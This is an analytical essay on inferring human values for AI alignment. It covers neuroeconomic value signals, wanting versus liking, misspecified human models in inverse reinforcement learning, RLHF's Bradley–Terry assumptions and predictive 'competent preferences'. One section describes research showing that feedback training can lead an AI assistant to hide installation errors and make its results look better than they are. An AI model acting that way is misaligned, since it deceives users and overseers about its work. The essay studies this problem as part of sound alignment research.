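If a person's brain contained a quantity that measured how good each option was for her and determined her choices, that quantity would be the obvious candidate for her reward function. Researchers in neuroeconomics, which studies the brain mechanisms of choice, have looked for such a quantity for more than twenty years. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, combined thirteen brain-imaging studies in which people received or chose things such as money, food, drink and the sight of attractive faces. When they mapped the point where value-related activity peaked in each study, the points lay close together in the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, neighbouring areas low at the front of the brain.

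This does not yet show a common scale, since one area could represent money and food in unrelated ways. Levy and Glimcher therefore set the stricter requirement that activity be equal whenever a person finds two different rewards equally desirable. Two studies had tested something like this. One had people trade money against time looking at attractive faces, and the other used certain and risky choices about money and food. Both found activity that matched the rate at which people exchanged one reward for the other. Even *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which argues against a common currency of value, accepts that the same regions appear to encode the subjective value of very different rewards.

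Activity that rises with reward may reflect something besides value, however. In *The valuation system*, Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) analysed 206 imaging studies and found one set of regions where activity was reported both to rise with value and to fall with it more often than chance would explain. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points to the possibility of confusing value with salience. A better reward is also more *salient*, meaning that it attracts more attention and arousal, so a study that uses only rewards can't easily separate the two. A packet of cigarettes and a photograph of a diseased lung might both be highly salient to the smoker.

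Recordings from single cells are more precise. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex responded to the value of a juice on offer, some to which juice the monkey chose, and some to the value of the chosen juice. Electrically stimulating the area could bias or disrupt the monkeys' choices, which suggests that the cells help produce them. But according to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, experiments that damage or silence the area have given conflicting results, and several other regions also carry value signals and affect decisions when researchers interfere with them.

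The experimenters found these cells by first inferring from a monkey's choices how much it valued each juice, then using those values to interpret the neural activity. This is reasonable for monkeys and juice. But if someone used the same method on the smoker after a bad day, her choice of a cigarette over chewing gum would give the cigarette the higher value, and cells that fired in proportion to that value would count as confirmation. The method is based on the assumption that her choices reveal her values, which is false if the craving model is right.

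Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that this difficulty may be insurmountable. Even if some neurons tracked a person's preferences perfectly, a researcher could show that they encode value rather than preference only by finding a case where the two diverge and the neurons follow value. But the researcher has no measure of value independent of behaviour, and so no way to recognise such a case. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". Someone with a perfect recording would still have to decide which of the person's choices express her values, and looking inside her head was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

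### Choosing without computing value

Hayden and Niv also doubt that the brain normally computes value, in the sense of a number for each option on a single scale. In an early study of monkeys, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. The cells' activity may therefore have reflected a comparison between the two. Hayden and Niv propose a test that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried. If the cells use a common scale on which values add up, an offer of two 0.05 ml juice rewards should produce about the same activity as an offer of one 0.10 ml reward.

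On their alternative account, the brain learns directly what to do. In an *actor-critic* system, a critic predicts how much reward is coming, and an actor becomes more inclined to take actions that turn out better than predicted. Suppose four actions yield one, two, three and three drops of juice. The actor may end up with inclinations of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes one of the best actions, but nobody could tell from its inclinations that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

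One experiment they cite fits this account well. Volunteers learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. The experimenters then offered them the worse option from the rewarding pair against the better option from the punishing pair. People tended to choose the one that sometimes punished them over the one that sometimes rewarded them. This makes sense if they had learned to pick one option in each pair and avoid the other, and carried these inclinations into the new choice, but it makes little sense if they had learned what each option was worth.

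If the smoker's evening cigarette comes from an inclination of this kind, her brain may contain no number for how much more she values abstaining than smoking. The 0.85 units from the noise formula would still summarise her thirty evenings, but only as part of the modeller's description, without corresponding to anything inside her.

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that an actor-critic system does use value while the person is learning, even if she doesn't consult it when she chooses. To adjust its inclinations, the system needs a reward signal that puts food, safety and everything else on one scale. Sripada concedes that people often use shortcuts, such as comparing flats on price alone if the prices differ enough, instead of choosing directly by overall value. But he thinks they use value to select the shortcut. He describes the evidence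 as contested. Some of his claims are about what a learning process must contain, and these don't show that the reward signal is what a person cares about.

Suppose nicotine gives the smoker a strong reward signal, and years of such signals have trained her to smoke after bad days. On the craving model, this signal is the source of her trouble. Treating it as her true goal would mean assuming that people value whatever trained them. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar assumption in attempts to explain biases as sensible behaviour in our ancestors' environment. Those attempts assume that people's goals are roughly evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

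Sripada's defence also makes the value signal less suitable as a fixed standard. If an employer likes two job candidates equally, A for personality and B for diligence, the arrival of a third candidate who closely resembles A makes the employer choose A much less often, while B's share hardly changes. Critics of a common currency treat such effects as evidence against it. Sripada answers that the brain builds up the value of each option as attention moves between attributes. Only B gains value when attention is on diligence, but A and the newcomer share the gains when it is on personality. A real value signal could therefore produce inconsistent choices. But because the signal depends on the other applicants, even a complete recording of it would not give the employer one ranking of A and B.

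The dispute also bears on Armstrong and Mindermann's unproved conjecture, which is more plausible if the brain has no division between goals and planning. A brain that mostly stores inclinations, as Hayden and Niv suggest, would have little such division. Sripada's account gives more hope of finding one, but we would find a training signal, which may not match anything the person would recognise as her goals.

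### Habit and planning

People seem to have more than one system for choosing. Psychologists designed the *two-step task* to separate habit-like learning, which repeats whatever has been rewarded, from planning with a model of how actions lead to outcomes. Each of two first choices usually leads to its own second stage and occasionally to the other's, and each stage gives a reward with its own probability. If a choice leads to its less usual stage and is rewarded there, someone guided by habit will repeat the choice, but a planner will switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the rewarded stage.

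Miller, in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, reports an experiment that used light to switch off the orbitofrontal cortex of rats at particular moments in a task. Doing this during the first choice had no effect on behaviour, but doing it during the second stage impaired what the rats learned from the outcome. A signal in this area can therefore follow value closely without deciding the present choice. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals don't need the area for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They favour the view that it stores knowledge about how a task works, which animals use to predict many kinds of outcomes.

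When habit and planning disagree, one might hope to learn from the brain which of them reflects what the person values. In Sripada's example, a planning system gives option A 12 units and option B 4, while a learned policy recommends B without scoring either option. These outputs are in different formats and have no common scale, so he suggests that the brain instead compares the systems by how accurate each has been and how much time and effort it takes. In one set of experiments that supports this, people planned more when the stakes were higher, but only where planning earned them more.

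An arbiter of this kind would help to predict what the smoker does. After a bad day, planning may take more effort than she can spare, so she acts from habit. But the arbiter only determines which system controls her behavior that evening. She might believe that it selects the wrong system whenever she is tired, and under the craving model she would be right. We also can't learn what she values from an arbiter that selects the more accurate system, because a system's accuracy at finding the best action depends on what counts as best for her.

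### Wanting and liking

The findings most relevant to smoking come from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues, who argue that the brain produces desire and pleasure by different means. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review, describes experiments that count against researchers' long-held view that dopamine, a chemical messenger, is the source of pleasure. Rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, eat more and work harder for food, and blocking dopamine has the opposite effects. But changes in dopamine do not reliably alter how much the animals appear to enjoy the rewards. In another experiment, animals with extra dopamine receptors of one type became less willing to work for a reward but showed no change in their signs of liking it.

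Berridge and Robinson put quotation marks around "wanting" when they mean the urge that dopamine helps to produce, as *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains. Without them, wanting is the ordinary desire for a goal that a person can state. Cues for a reward trigger the urge, and its strength depends on what the person has learned about the cue and on the state of her dopamine system. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* cites experiments in which pictures of cigarettes led smokers to smoke more even after they had smoked their fill. In addiction, the urge can persist long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure, even though the addict knows it does harm, according to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*.

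This neuroscientific evidence could change what we think of the smoker in a way that a count of her cigarettes couldn't. Suppose she lights up mainly when she sees a packet, gets little pleasure from smoking, and consistently says she wants to stop. The model in which she just likes an occasional cigarette would then look much worse, because it predicts that she enjoys them.

But it does not follow that the smoker's urge is an error or that pleasure is what she values. A parent who gets up at four in the morning for a crying baby may not enjoy it but would still deny that it was a mistake. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters will look for a person's values in liking, someone who thinks that people value what they pursue will look in "wanting", and someone who trusts considered judgement will look in the person's stated goals. Most people would side with the smoker's stated goal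 because of their views about addiction and self-control, which the dopamine experiments neither support nor contradict.

Liking a thing and being willing to act to get it may diverge in only a small part of life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, argues that the two normally go closely together. Some apparent gaps are only a matter of timing. If someone has an even chance of getting a juice worth 1 unit to her, its expected value is 0.5 beforehand, and her pleasure is worth 1 if it arrives. On this view, an AI could usually use either signal and reach much the same answer about everyday choices like lunch. It would still need a rule for choosing between the signals in cases like cigarettes, where a mistake does more harm.

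Self-control raises a similar difficulty for measuring values in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* cites evidence that another frontal region alters the value signal there when people exercise self-control. If the smoker resists a cigarette, the signal for it may be lower than a moment earlier. The scanner would record both signals, and one could call the later one her real valuation, or call the earlier one real and the later one suppressed.

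### What people want and how motivation works

Some alignment researchers prefer to start from the mechanisms of motivation. One of them suggested to Steiner that he could drop most of his talk of models and say instead that people have many preferences, which conflict more in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, where someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, a preference against killing conflicts with a preference for saving lives. The researcher compared this account to describing a person as a collection of *subagents*, each with its own aims.

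Steiner accepted the rewording but thought the comparison with subagents was shallow. Some behaviour looks like dealings between agents, as when people hide temptations from themselves or reward themselves for doing chores. But his two preferences about the trolley do not work this way, because he is not going to push the lever one way for a while in return for pushing it the other way later. He added that any physical system, even a thermostat, can be described in several ways. People who speak of subagents usually mean a couple of dozen fairly distinct ones, whereas he was thinking of something like ten thousand models of a person, most of them overlapping.

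The researcher replied that Steiner had missed the point. Steiner was asking how an AI would model what a human wants, while the researcher was studying the mechanisms of human motivation and had suggested only that the two inquiries had run into parallel problems. This view seems better. Studying mechanisms can answer questions that an external model leaves to guesswork. If the smoker's urge depends on cues and dopamine, one can predict the effect of a pill that blocked it, though nobody has ever seen her take one. Studying mechanisms can also show that a conflict within her is real and not a product of how someone fitted a model. Neither result determines which side of the conflict an AI should take.

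Evidence about the brain's mechanisms also does more than behaviour to rule out the strange models from the formal proof. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* reports that cells in the orbitofrontal cortex respond less to an odour that signals a juice once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. A brain that tracks rewards in this way is a poor match for the indifferent planner, a model in which a person's wants have no effect on what she does. This inference assumes that the parts of a model should correspond to parts of the brain, which is easy to accept. A limit on how wrong her inner estimates can be would likewise rule out the model in which she wants to smoke every evening and habitually picks the worse option.

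The ordinary models are harder to rule out. In the craving model, the smoker's preference for abstinence was 0.85 units plus b, the extra appeal that craving gives a cigarette. Research on "wanting" might one day provide a figure for b by measuring how strongly a packet on the table pulls her towards smoking. But adding that figure to her preference for abstinence assumes that the pull is a bias. Someone who regards it as one of her desires could accept the same measurement and leave her preference at 0.85.

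## How much a wrong model of the person changes the inferred values

Engineers who build a value-learning system must decide whether the pull of a packet on the table is a bias or a desire. Their software needs a formula that connects what a person wants with what she does, and different formulas lead to different inferred values. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such a formula to infer what a person wants from what she does. The engineers first choose a *behavioural model*, a planner they fix in advance because, without a fixed planner, any reward function can provably fit any behaviour. An algorithm then searches for the reward function whose policy best matches the observed behaviour.

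In the simplest behavioural model, people always choose the best action, so a single mistake contradicts it. A common replacement is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which a person in situation s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action, like α in the earlier calculation about the smoker. Under this model, people often make mistakes that lose little reward and rarely make mistakes that lose a lot, so it can't account for someone who habitually makes a mistake of the second kind.

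### The same evenings under two models

Suppose the smoker now smokes on twenty of thirty evenings. A cigarette gives her 2 units of pleasure immediately, but coughing and regret reduce her well-being by c units the next morning. Her odds of smoking are 2 to 1, so if β is 1, smoking must seem better to her in the evening by ln 2, or about 0.69 units. The Boltzmann model assumes that her choices differ from her interests only because of noise, so 2 − c = 0.69 and c is 1.31. Under this model, smoking is good for her overall, and the ten evenings when she abstained were mistakes.

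Perhaps, though, she consistently gives too little weight to the next morning. Psychologists often describe this as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a delay of d days divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd. Someone who discounts like this may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in thirty-one days to $100 in thirty. If k is 1, the smoker counts the next morning's harm, c, at half its size, so 2 − c/2 = 0.69 and c is 2.61. Each cigarette then does her 0.61 units more harm than good. Both models predict twenty cigarettes in thirty evenings, but an AI using the first would buy them for her, while an AI using the second would help her stop. If she got less than 1.39 units of pleasure from each cigarette instead of 2, smoking would be worth it under both models.

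Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such reversals can happen. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model is sure to identify the best actions only if the person takes the best action more often than any worse one in every situation. If she does, it doesn't matter whether her lapses are random or systematic. So nine lapses in thirty evenings would not mislead the observer about which action is better, but twenty would. The result also depends on what counts as one situation. If the smoker has only nine bad days and smokes after all of them, an observer who treats bad days as a separate situation will conclude that smoking is the better action on those evenings.

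An observer can identify the best action correctly and still get the rest of the ranking wrong. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model guarantees a correct ranking of all policies only if nothing but the value of β is wrong. If the model instead assumes that people always choose the best action, any error in it removes that guarantee.

### Experiments with simulated people

Evans and colleagues, whose algorithm allows for short-sightedness and false beliefs, ran experiments in which simulated agents walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but she passes a doughnut shop just before she arrives and eats at the shop instead. She preferred the café when she set out but did not foresee that the doughnuts would tempt her at close range. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

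In a further test, one agent ate doughnuts on two occasions and reached the café once, by the longer route. An algorithm without short-sightedness inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. When the algorithm included short-sightedness, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Of fifty volunteers who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought that the agent preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. In a separate experiment, 120 volunteers gave their highest ratings to explanations in which an agent gave in to temptation or avoided it, but they had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café.

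False beliefs matter in the same way. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, her long walk could mean that she wanted noodles and settled for the café when she found the door locked. In that case, her eating at the café wouldn't show that she preferred it.

An algorithm of this kind works only if its designers know which biases to include. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But if the only bias in the model is a tendency to favor immediate rewards, the algorithm may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI that acted on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

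Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. Since behaviour alone can't determine both planner and rewards, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that they knew the rewards in some tasks or that the person was close to optimal. They tested algorithms on random 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, with twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator. Some demonstrators were short-sighted or misjudged risks, and half also had Boltzmann noise in their choices. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then planned perfectly with the rewards it had inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also moved the walls and tested how well each algorithm predicted the demonstrator's actions.

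| What the algorithm assumed or learned | Reward earned, average over all demonstrators | Reward earned, demonstrator with noise but no other bias | That demonstrator's actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% | 8.5% | 56.7% |
| Assumed Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 91.4% | 60.9% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% | 91.3% | 60.8% |
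| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 67.1% |

When the algorithm wrongly assumed that the demonstrator chose perfectly, a little noise in the demonstrator's choices ruined the inference, because the algorithm treated every mistake as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted. The algorithm that learned the planner and the rewards together, without starting from a near-optimal planner, predicted the noisy demonstrator best but earned almost no reward. Nothing in its training favoured a sensible planner over a strange one, so it could predict well with rewards that were useless to the person.

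Learning the biases did better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but it required a neural network that could only approximate planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, using an exact model of planning led to 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximating planning was larger than the gain from learning biases. They tested only simulated people, who probably planned more consistently from one task to the next than real people do.

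A bias can even make inference easier if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, so an observer learns nothing about them from its choice. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it values more. According to Skalse and Abate, the same research found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

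### Whether small errors stay small

Every model of a person is at least slightly wrong, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred values. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden quantity θ measures how strongly she favours the upper end. She follows the Boltzmann formula with one exception. If she strongly favours the lower end, she is about a billion times as likely as the formula predicts to pick from one extremely narrow range, say around 0.9. The range is so narrow that her behaviour as a whole hardly differs from the formula. But an observer who uses the formula and sees only that she picked 0.9 would infer that she probably favours the upper end, when the exception makes it far more likely that she favours the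 lower.

Such a person is improbable, since her quirk has to fall exactly on the data that the observer happens to have. Hong and colleagues looked for conditions that exclude her and found one, *strong log-concavity*. It roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the error in the model. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the model's error is a standard measure of the gap between the action probabilities it predicts and the real ones. They also found a simple navigation task that violates this natural-sounding condition.

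They also tested ten volunteers, who played a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from how the volunteers flew. The volunteers allowed too little for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who took them for skilled pilots would infer the wrong position for the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the volunteers and gradually mixed it into the model of a skilled pilot. The error in the inferred position fell as the mixture came closer to the volunteers' real behaviour. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which way to adjust the model because they already had the correct one, and the reward function had only one unknown number.

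Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They objected that Hong and colleagues measured the distance between reward functions by comparing their numerical values. By that measure, a reward function with tiny values is close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite order. Skalse and Abate's measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. By this measure, an arbitrarily small change in a person's observed behaviour can produce almost the largest possible error under the Boltzmann model, or any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward.

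With β at 1, the smoker smokes on 49.75% of evenings if she prefers abstinence by 0.01 units and on 50.25% if she prefers smoking by the same amount, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. She would lose little if an AI got a preference this weak wrong. But her behaviour determines only the product of β and the strength of her preference, so an observer who doesn't know β can't tell how strong the preference is or whether the reversal matters.

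Skalse and Abate found the same fragility when the observer is slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future. Adding Φ(s) to the rewards in state s and subtracting the discounted Φ of the next state leaves behaviour unchanged. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95 per step when the person's is 0.96. The added terms cancel at 0.95, but at 0.96 they leave a spurious bonus of 0.01 × Φ for reaching each state. If Φ is 1,000 for some state, the observer can accept a reward function that gives a bonus of 10 units for going there, though the person has no such desire. A small mistake about what the person's actions lead to causes a similar problem. A mistake about β does not affect the ranking of policies.

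In simulations by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, small mistakes about the discount factor led to small errors. The two results are consistent, because a spurious Φ can't be added to a reward function with only one unknown number. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may help, but the restriction must not exclude the true one. Their theorems concern what an algorithm can guarantee, and an algorithm biased toward small rewards might never add a Φ of 1,000. How often real data lead to errors of this size is an open question.

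### Comparisons between a language model's answers

Developers of language models often learn what people want through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People choose the better of two outputs, an algorithm infers a score for each output from their choices, and the developers train the system to produce outputs with high scores. The usual formula relating scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model (1952). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as 1/(1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))), where G is the score. This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options. If it is correct, enough comparisons determine every difference between scores, and so determine which behaviour is best.

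The Bradley–Terry model is therefore a simple human model. It gives a person one score for each output and treats every choice of the lower-scoring output as noise, whether she changed her mind since yesterday or clicked the wrong button. When developers pool many people's choices, disagreement between people also becomes noise. Anything that sways people regularly becomes part of the score. Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to a more accurate one in 60 of 100 comparisons. With β at 1, the flattering answer scores higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. But if flattery is a bias that adds 1 unit to the answer's appeal when people choose, without making it better, then the accurate answer is better by 0.59. The comparisons fit both accounts, so a developer who uses the standard formula is assuming that flattery is not a bias.

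People also misjudge outputs because they can't see everything the system did. Lang and colleagues describe an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user, an untouched system is worth 0, and a user who sees no error message thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant changed nothing. She then values what she sees at −0.5, and she prefers a hidden failure to a visible one with odds of about 90 to 1. From these odds, the standard formula gives the hidden failure 4.5 units more than the visible one, though both are worth −5. Training will therefore reward the assistant for hiding errors.

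Lang and colleagues proved that when people see only part of what happened, training on their comparisons can lead a system to make its results look better than they are, to give up real value to make a good impression, or both. They then added the person's beliefs to the formula, which now assumes that she compares the values she expects given what she has seen. If the developers know her beliefs, this correction sometimes determines all the scores up to a constant. In other cases, so much ambiguity remains that a system could still do arbitrarily badly.

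Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent a belief as a list of features that a person thinks are present, each with a strength, because it is unrealistic to suppose that people assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Her feedback is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes the feature. Their example is an older experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can count her approval as a reward for grasping.

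Ambiguity remains if her beliefs about the features always match. Suppose every video that makes her believe the hand grasped the ball also makes her believe, to the same degree, that it moved smoothly. Her feedback then reveals only the combined value of the two features, which is a problem if the robot can do one without the other. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Developers may not need her exact list of features, because a richer list works if weighted sums can convert it into hers. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained AI models could supply such a list, but their work is theoretical and they present this as a preliminary proposal.

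A model that includes the person's beliefs can treat some bad feedback as a factual mistake, but someone still has to decide which feedback to treat that way. The evaluator who approved of the hand in front of the ball was surely fooled, but someone who prefers the flattering answer may wrongly believe it is more accurate, or may know it is less accurate and enjoy the flattery.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using a single score. They argue that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure. Suppose someone chooses equally often between a kind answer and a frank one, so that Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores. She also prefers a corrected version of the kind answer to the original nine times in ten. The formula then implies that she will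 prefer the corrected version to the frank answer nine times in ten as well. If she still chooses equally often between those two, no set of scores fits her choices, and the developer's algorithm will treat the mismatch as more noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align AI systems with norms that suit the systems' social roles and that the people affected would negotiate. An assistant that follows such norms would still need some model of its user to interpret what she wants.

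### The standard behind the errors

Researchers can call an inferred reward function wrong only if they have a correct one to compare it with. Shah and colleagues programmed the correct rewards into their demonstrators, Hong and colleagues assumed that the volunteers wanted to land on the pad, and Skalse and Abate's theorems assume that a true reward function exists. The finding that inferred values are sensitive to the model is therefore compatible with there being a correct model. Armstrong could reply that a simulated demonstrator has true rewards because a programmer gave it some, and that nobody did this for the smoker. That may be true, but the experiments and theorems can't show it, since they assume true rewards. They do show that believing in true values doesn't make the choice of model less important. Someone who is certain that there is a fact about whether the smoker is better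 off smoking still has to decide whether to model her choices as noisy or short-sighted before he can infer that fact from her twenty cigarettes.

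## Ranking models by how well they predict

The noisy model and the short-sighted model of the smoker both predict twenty cigarettes in thirty evenings, but one may be better at predicting how she would react to a higher price, a locked cupboard or a week away from her friends. A modeller who doesn't want to rely on his own views about craving could therefore keep whichever model predicts best across many situations, as scientists do with models of other things. Steiner, who examined this standard, calls a preference *competent* if attributing it to a person makes a model of that person very useful for prediction.

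His example is a preference for two bananas over one. He has this preference competently if a model in which he prefers two reliably predicts what he does in a wide range of contexts, especially ones he is likely to meet. He does not have it competently if his answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which he reads arguments about bananas, and the preference helps explain nothing else he wants. He might still say he prefers two, but nobody could predict much from that.

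A competent preference can cover a very small part of someone's life. Steiner compares such preferences to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law ignores the forces between molecules and fails when a gas is close to condensing, but it works well for the air in a tyre, and people accept it even though it doesn't describe every particle. Dennett defends "real patterns" in a similar way. Steiner thinks people have many such regularities, with no complete utility function behind them.

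A reader asked what it would mean to violate a preference that is defined by prediction. Steiner answered that it means the person doesn't get what she competently prefers. He added that competence depends on how well a model predicts her, not on how often she gets what she wants. He was responding to the worry that if an AI only ever gives her one banana, the best predictor might seem to be that she prefers two except when the AI gives her one, and then nobody could violate her preference. Even if she has only ever had one banana at a time, she can still competently prefer two if wanting two explains how she has reacted to this. She might, for instance, keep offering people an orange for a second banana.

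### A score for the banana eater

Steiner suggests measuring competence as bits of predictive usefulness, over some timescale, minus bits of model complexity. If a model gives probability p to what a person then does, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. Guessing by coin toss has a loss of one bit for each choice between two options, so a model's usefulness is the number of bits by which its total loss is lower than the coin's.

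Suppose a woman chooses every day between a plate with one banana and a plate with two, and takes two on 90 days out of 100. (These figures and the lengths of the models below are invented.) If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to her taking two, encoding her choices with it takes 0.15 bits on each of those 90 days and 3.32 bits on each of the other ten. The total is 47 bits, which is 53 fewer than using one bit per choice. Suppose also that she takes the nearer plate on 98 of the 100 days, because the cook usually puts the two bananas closer to her.

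| Model of the woman | Bits saved over 100 choices | Length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers two bananas, errs one time in ten | 53 | 12 | 41 |
| Prefers one banana, errs one time in ten | −200 | 12 | −212 |
| Prefers one banana, takes the worse option nine times in ten | 53 | 14 | 39 |
| Has no preferences, reaches for the nearer plate | 86 | 40 | 46 |

The ordinary model in which she prefers one banana scores much worse than the model in which she prefers two. But a model in which she prefers one and habitually takes the worse option scores almost as well as the model in which she prefers two, because it makes identical predictions and is only two bits longer, to include the reversal. More data would not widen this gap, because both models save the same number of bits on every further choice. This is the flipped pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, in a setting where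 the modeller explicitly rewards short models that predict well.

The model with the highest score contains no preferences. Over 50 choices at the same rates, the preference for two bananas would have scored 15 and the rule about the nearer plate only 3, because a long model needs many observations to make up for its length. So whether the best model of this woman includes a preference depends on the timescale. A new experiment might reverse the ranking again. If someone puts the two bananas across the room and she walks over to get them, the rule about the nearer plate predicts badly. Steiner's requirement that a model should predict across many contexts helps, but the modeller still has to decide which contexts count and how much.

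### Which models may compete

Steiner points out that the highest-scoring model of a person may contain nothing that plays the role of preferences, so it may not be usable to define that person's most competent preferences. He accepts that no one with unlimited computing power would describe people as driven by goals. With enough computing power, one could simulate the smoker's brain and predict every cigarette she smokes without referring to what she wants.

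He therefore restricts the search to *agent-shaped* models, which contain something that plays this role, perhaps in a search over actions or future states. In an early version of his post, he called the definition of this set "somewhat magical", meaning that it should be possible but nobody knows how to do it.

Even an agent-shaped model can misrepresent a person's values if it ignores human limits. Some sequence of keystrokes would presumably describe a cure for cancer, and Steiner is physically able to type it. If a model treats every physically possible action as available to him, the obvious explanation for his not typing it is that he likes cancer. The model therefore needs to represent which actions are really open to a person. For now, Steiner asks readers to judge this by common sense, which he says is connected with meta-preferences, such as people's preferences about how others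 should model them.

These restrictions change the standard. A modeller could exclude the model in which the woman habitually takes the worse option because people are not like that. He would surely be right, but he could not have learned this from the predictive score. He is using a normative assumption and then ranking the remaining models by prediction.

### When one preference is obvious

Often the choice of model makes no practical difference. In Steiner's example, trainers rewarded dolphins with fish for each piece of rubbish they removed from their pool. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it up, delivering it in small pieces to get more fish. Everyone who hears this story immediately models the trainers as wanting a clean pool and the dolphins as wanting fish.

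The hypothesis that the trainers wanted a pool full of small pieces of rubbish predicts their behaviour far worse, because it doesn't explain why they would reward the removal of rubbish or change the scheme once they noticed the hoard. Steiner calls a preference *one-sided* when attributing it has such an overwhelming predictive advantage. An AI could use one-sided preferences to rule out some plans without settling the disputed questions about a person. For example, poisoning the smoker's cigarettes would violate her one-sided preference for staying alive, whether her craving is a bias or a desire.

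### What good prediction leaves out

An AI can't avoid violating every competent preference, because competent preferences conflict. Steiner wants bacon and also wants to stay slim. Both preferences help predict what he does, and every possible future disappoints him in some respect. The AI also shouldn't just side with the more competent preference, because addiction can make people very predictable. The smoker's desire for a cigarette after a bad day might score higher than her wish to be healthy, which affects her behavior only now and then.

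Competence also differs from importance. Steiner notes that someone may hold dear a value that is still unclear to him, while trading rationally in something trivial. The score makes this worse, because a preference scores higher the more often it is useful for prediction. Suppose a man chooses between coffee and tea every morning. Knowing which he prefers could save up to 365 bits a year. Whether he would want doctors to keep him on life support may come up once, and knowing the answer saves at most one bit on that choice. It might save a few more by predicting what he says about it, but an AI that weighted his preferences by their scores would still give much more weight to his choice of drink than to his wishes about life support.

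Steiner thinks there is a limit to this, and asks how important a preference can be if it is basically worthless for predicting someone. His point seems fair for a person who is free to act and speak, but less convincing for someone who has never had the chance to act on a preference or who has good reason to hide it.

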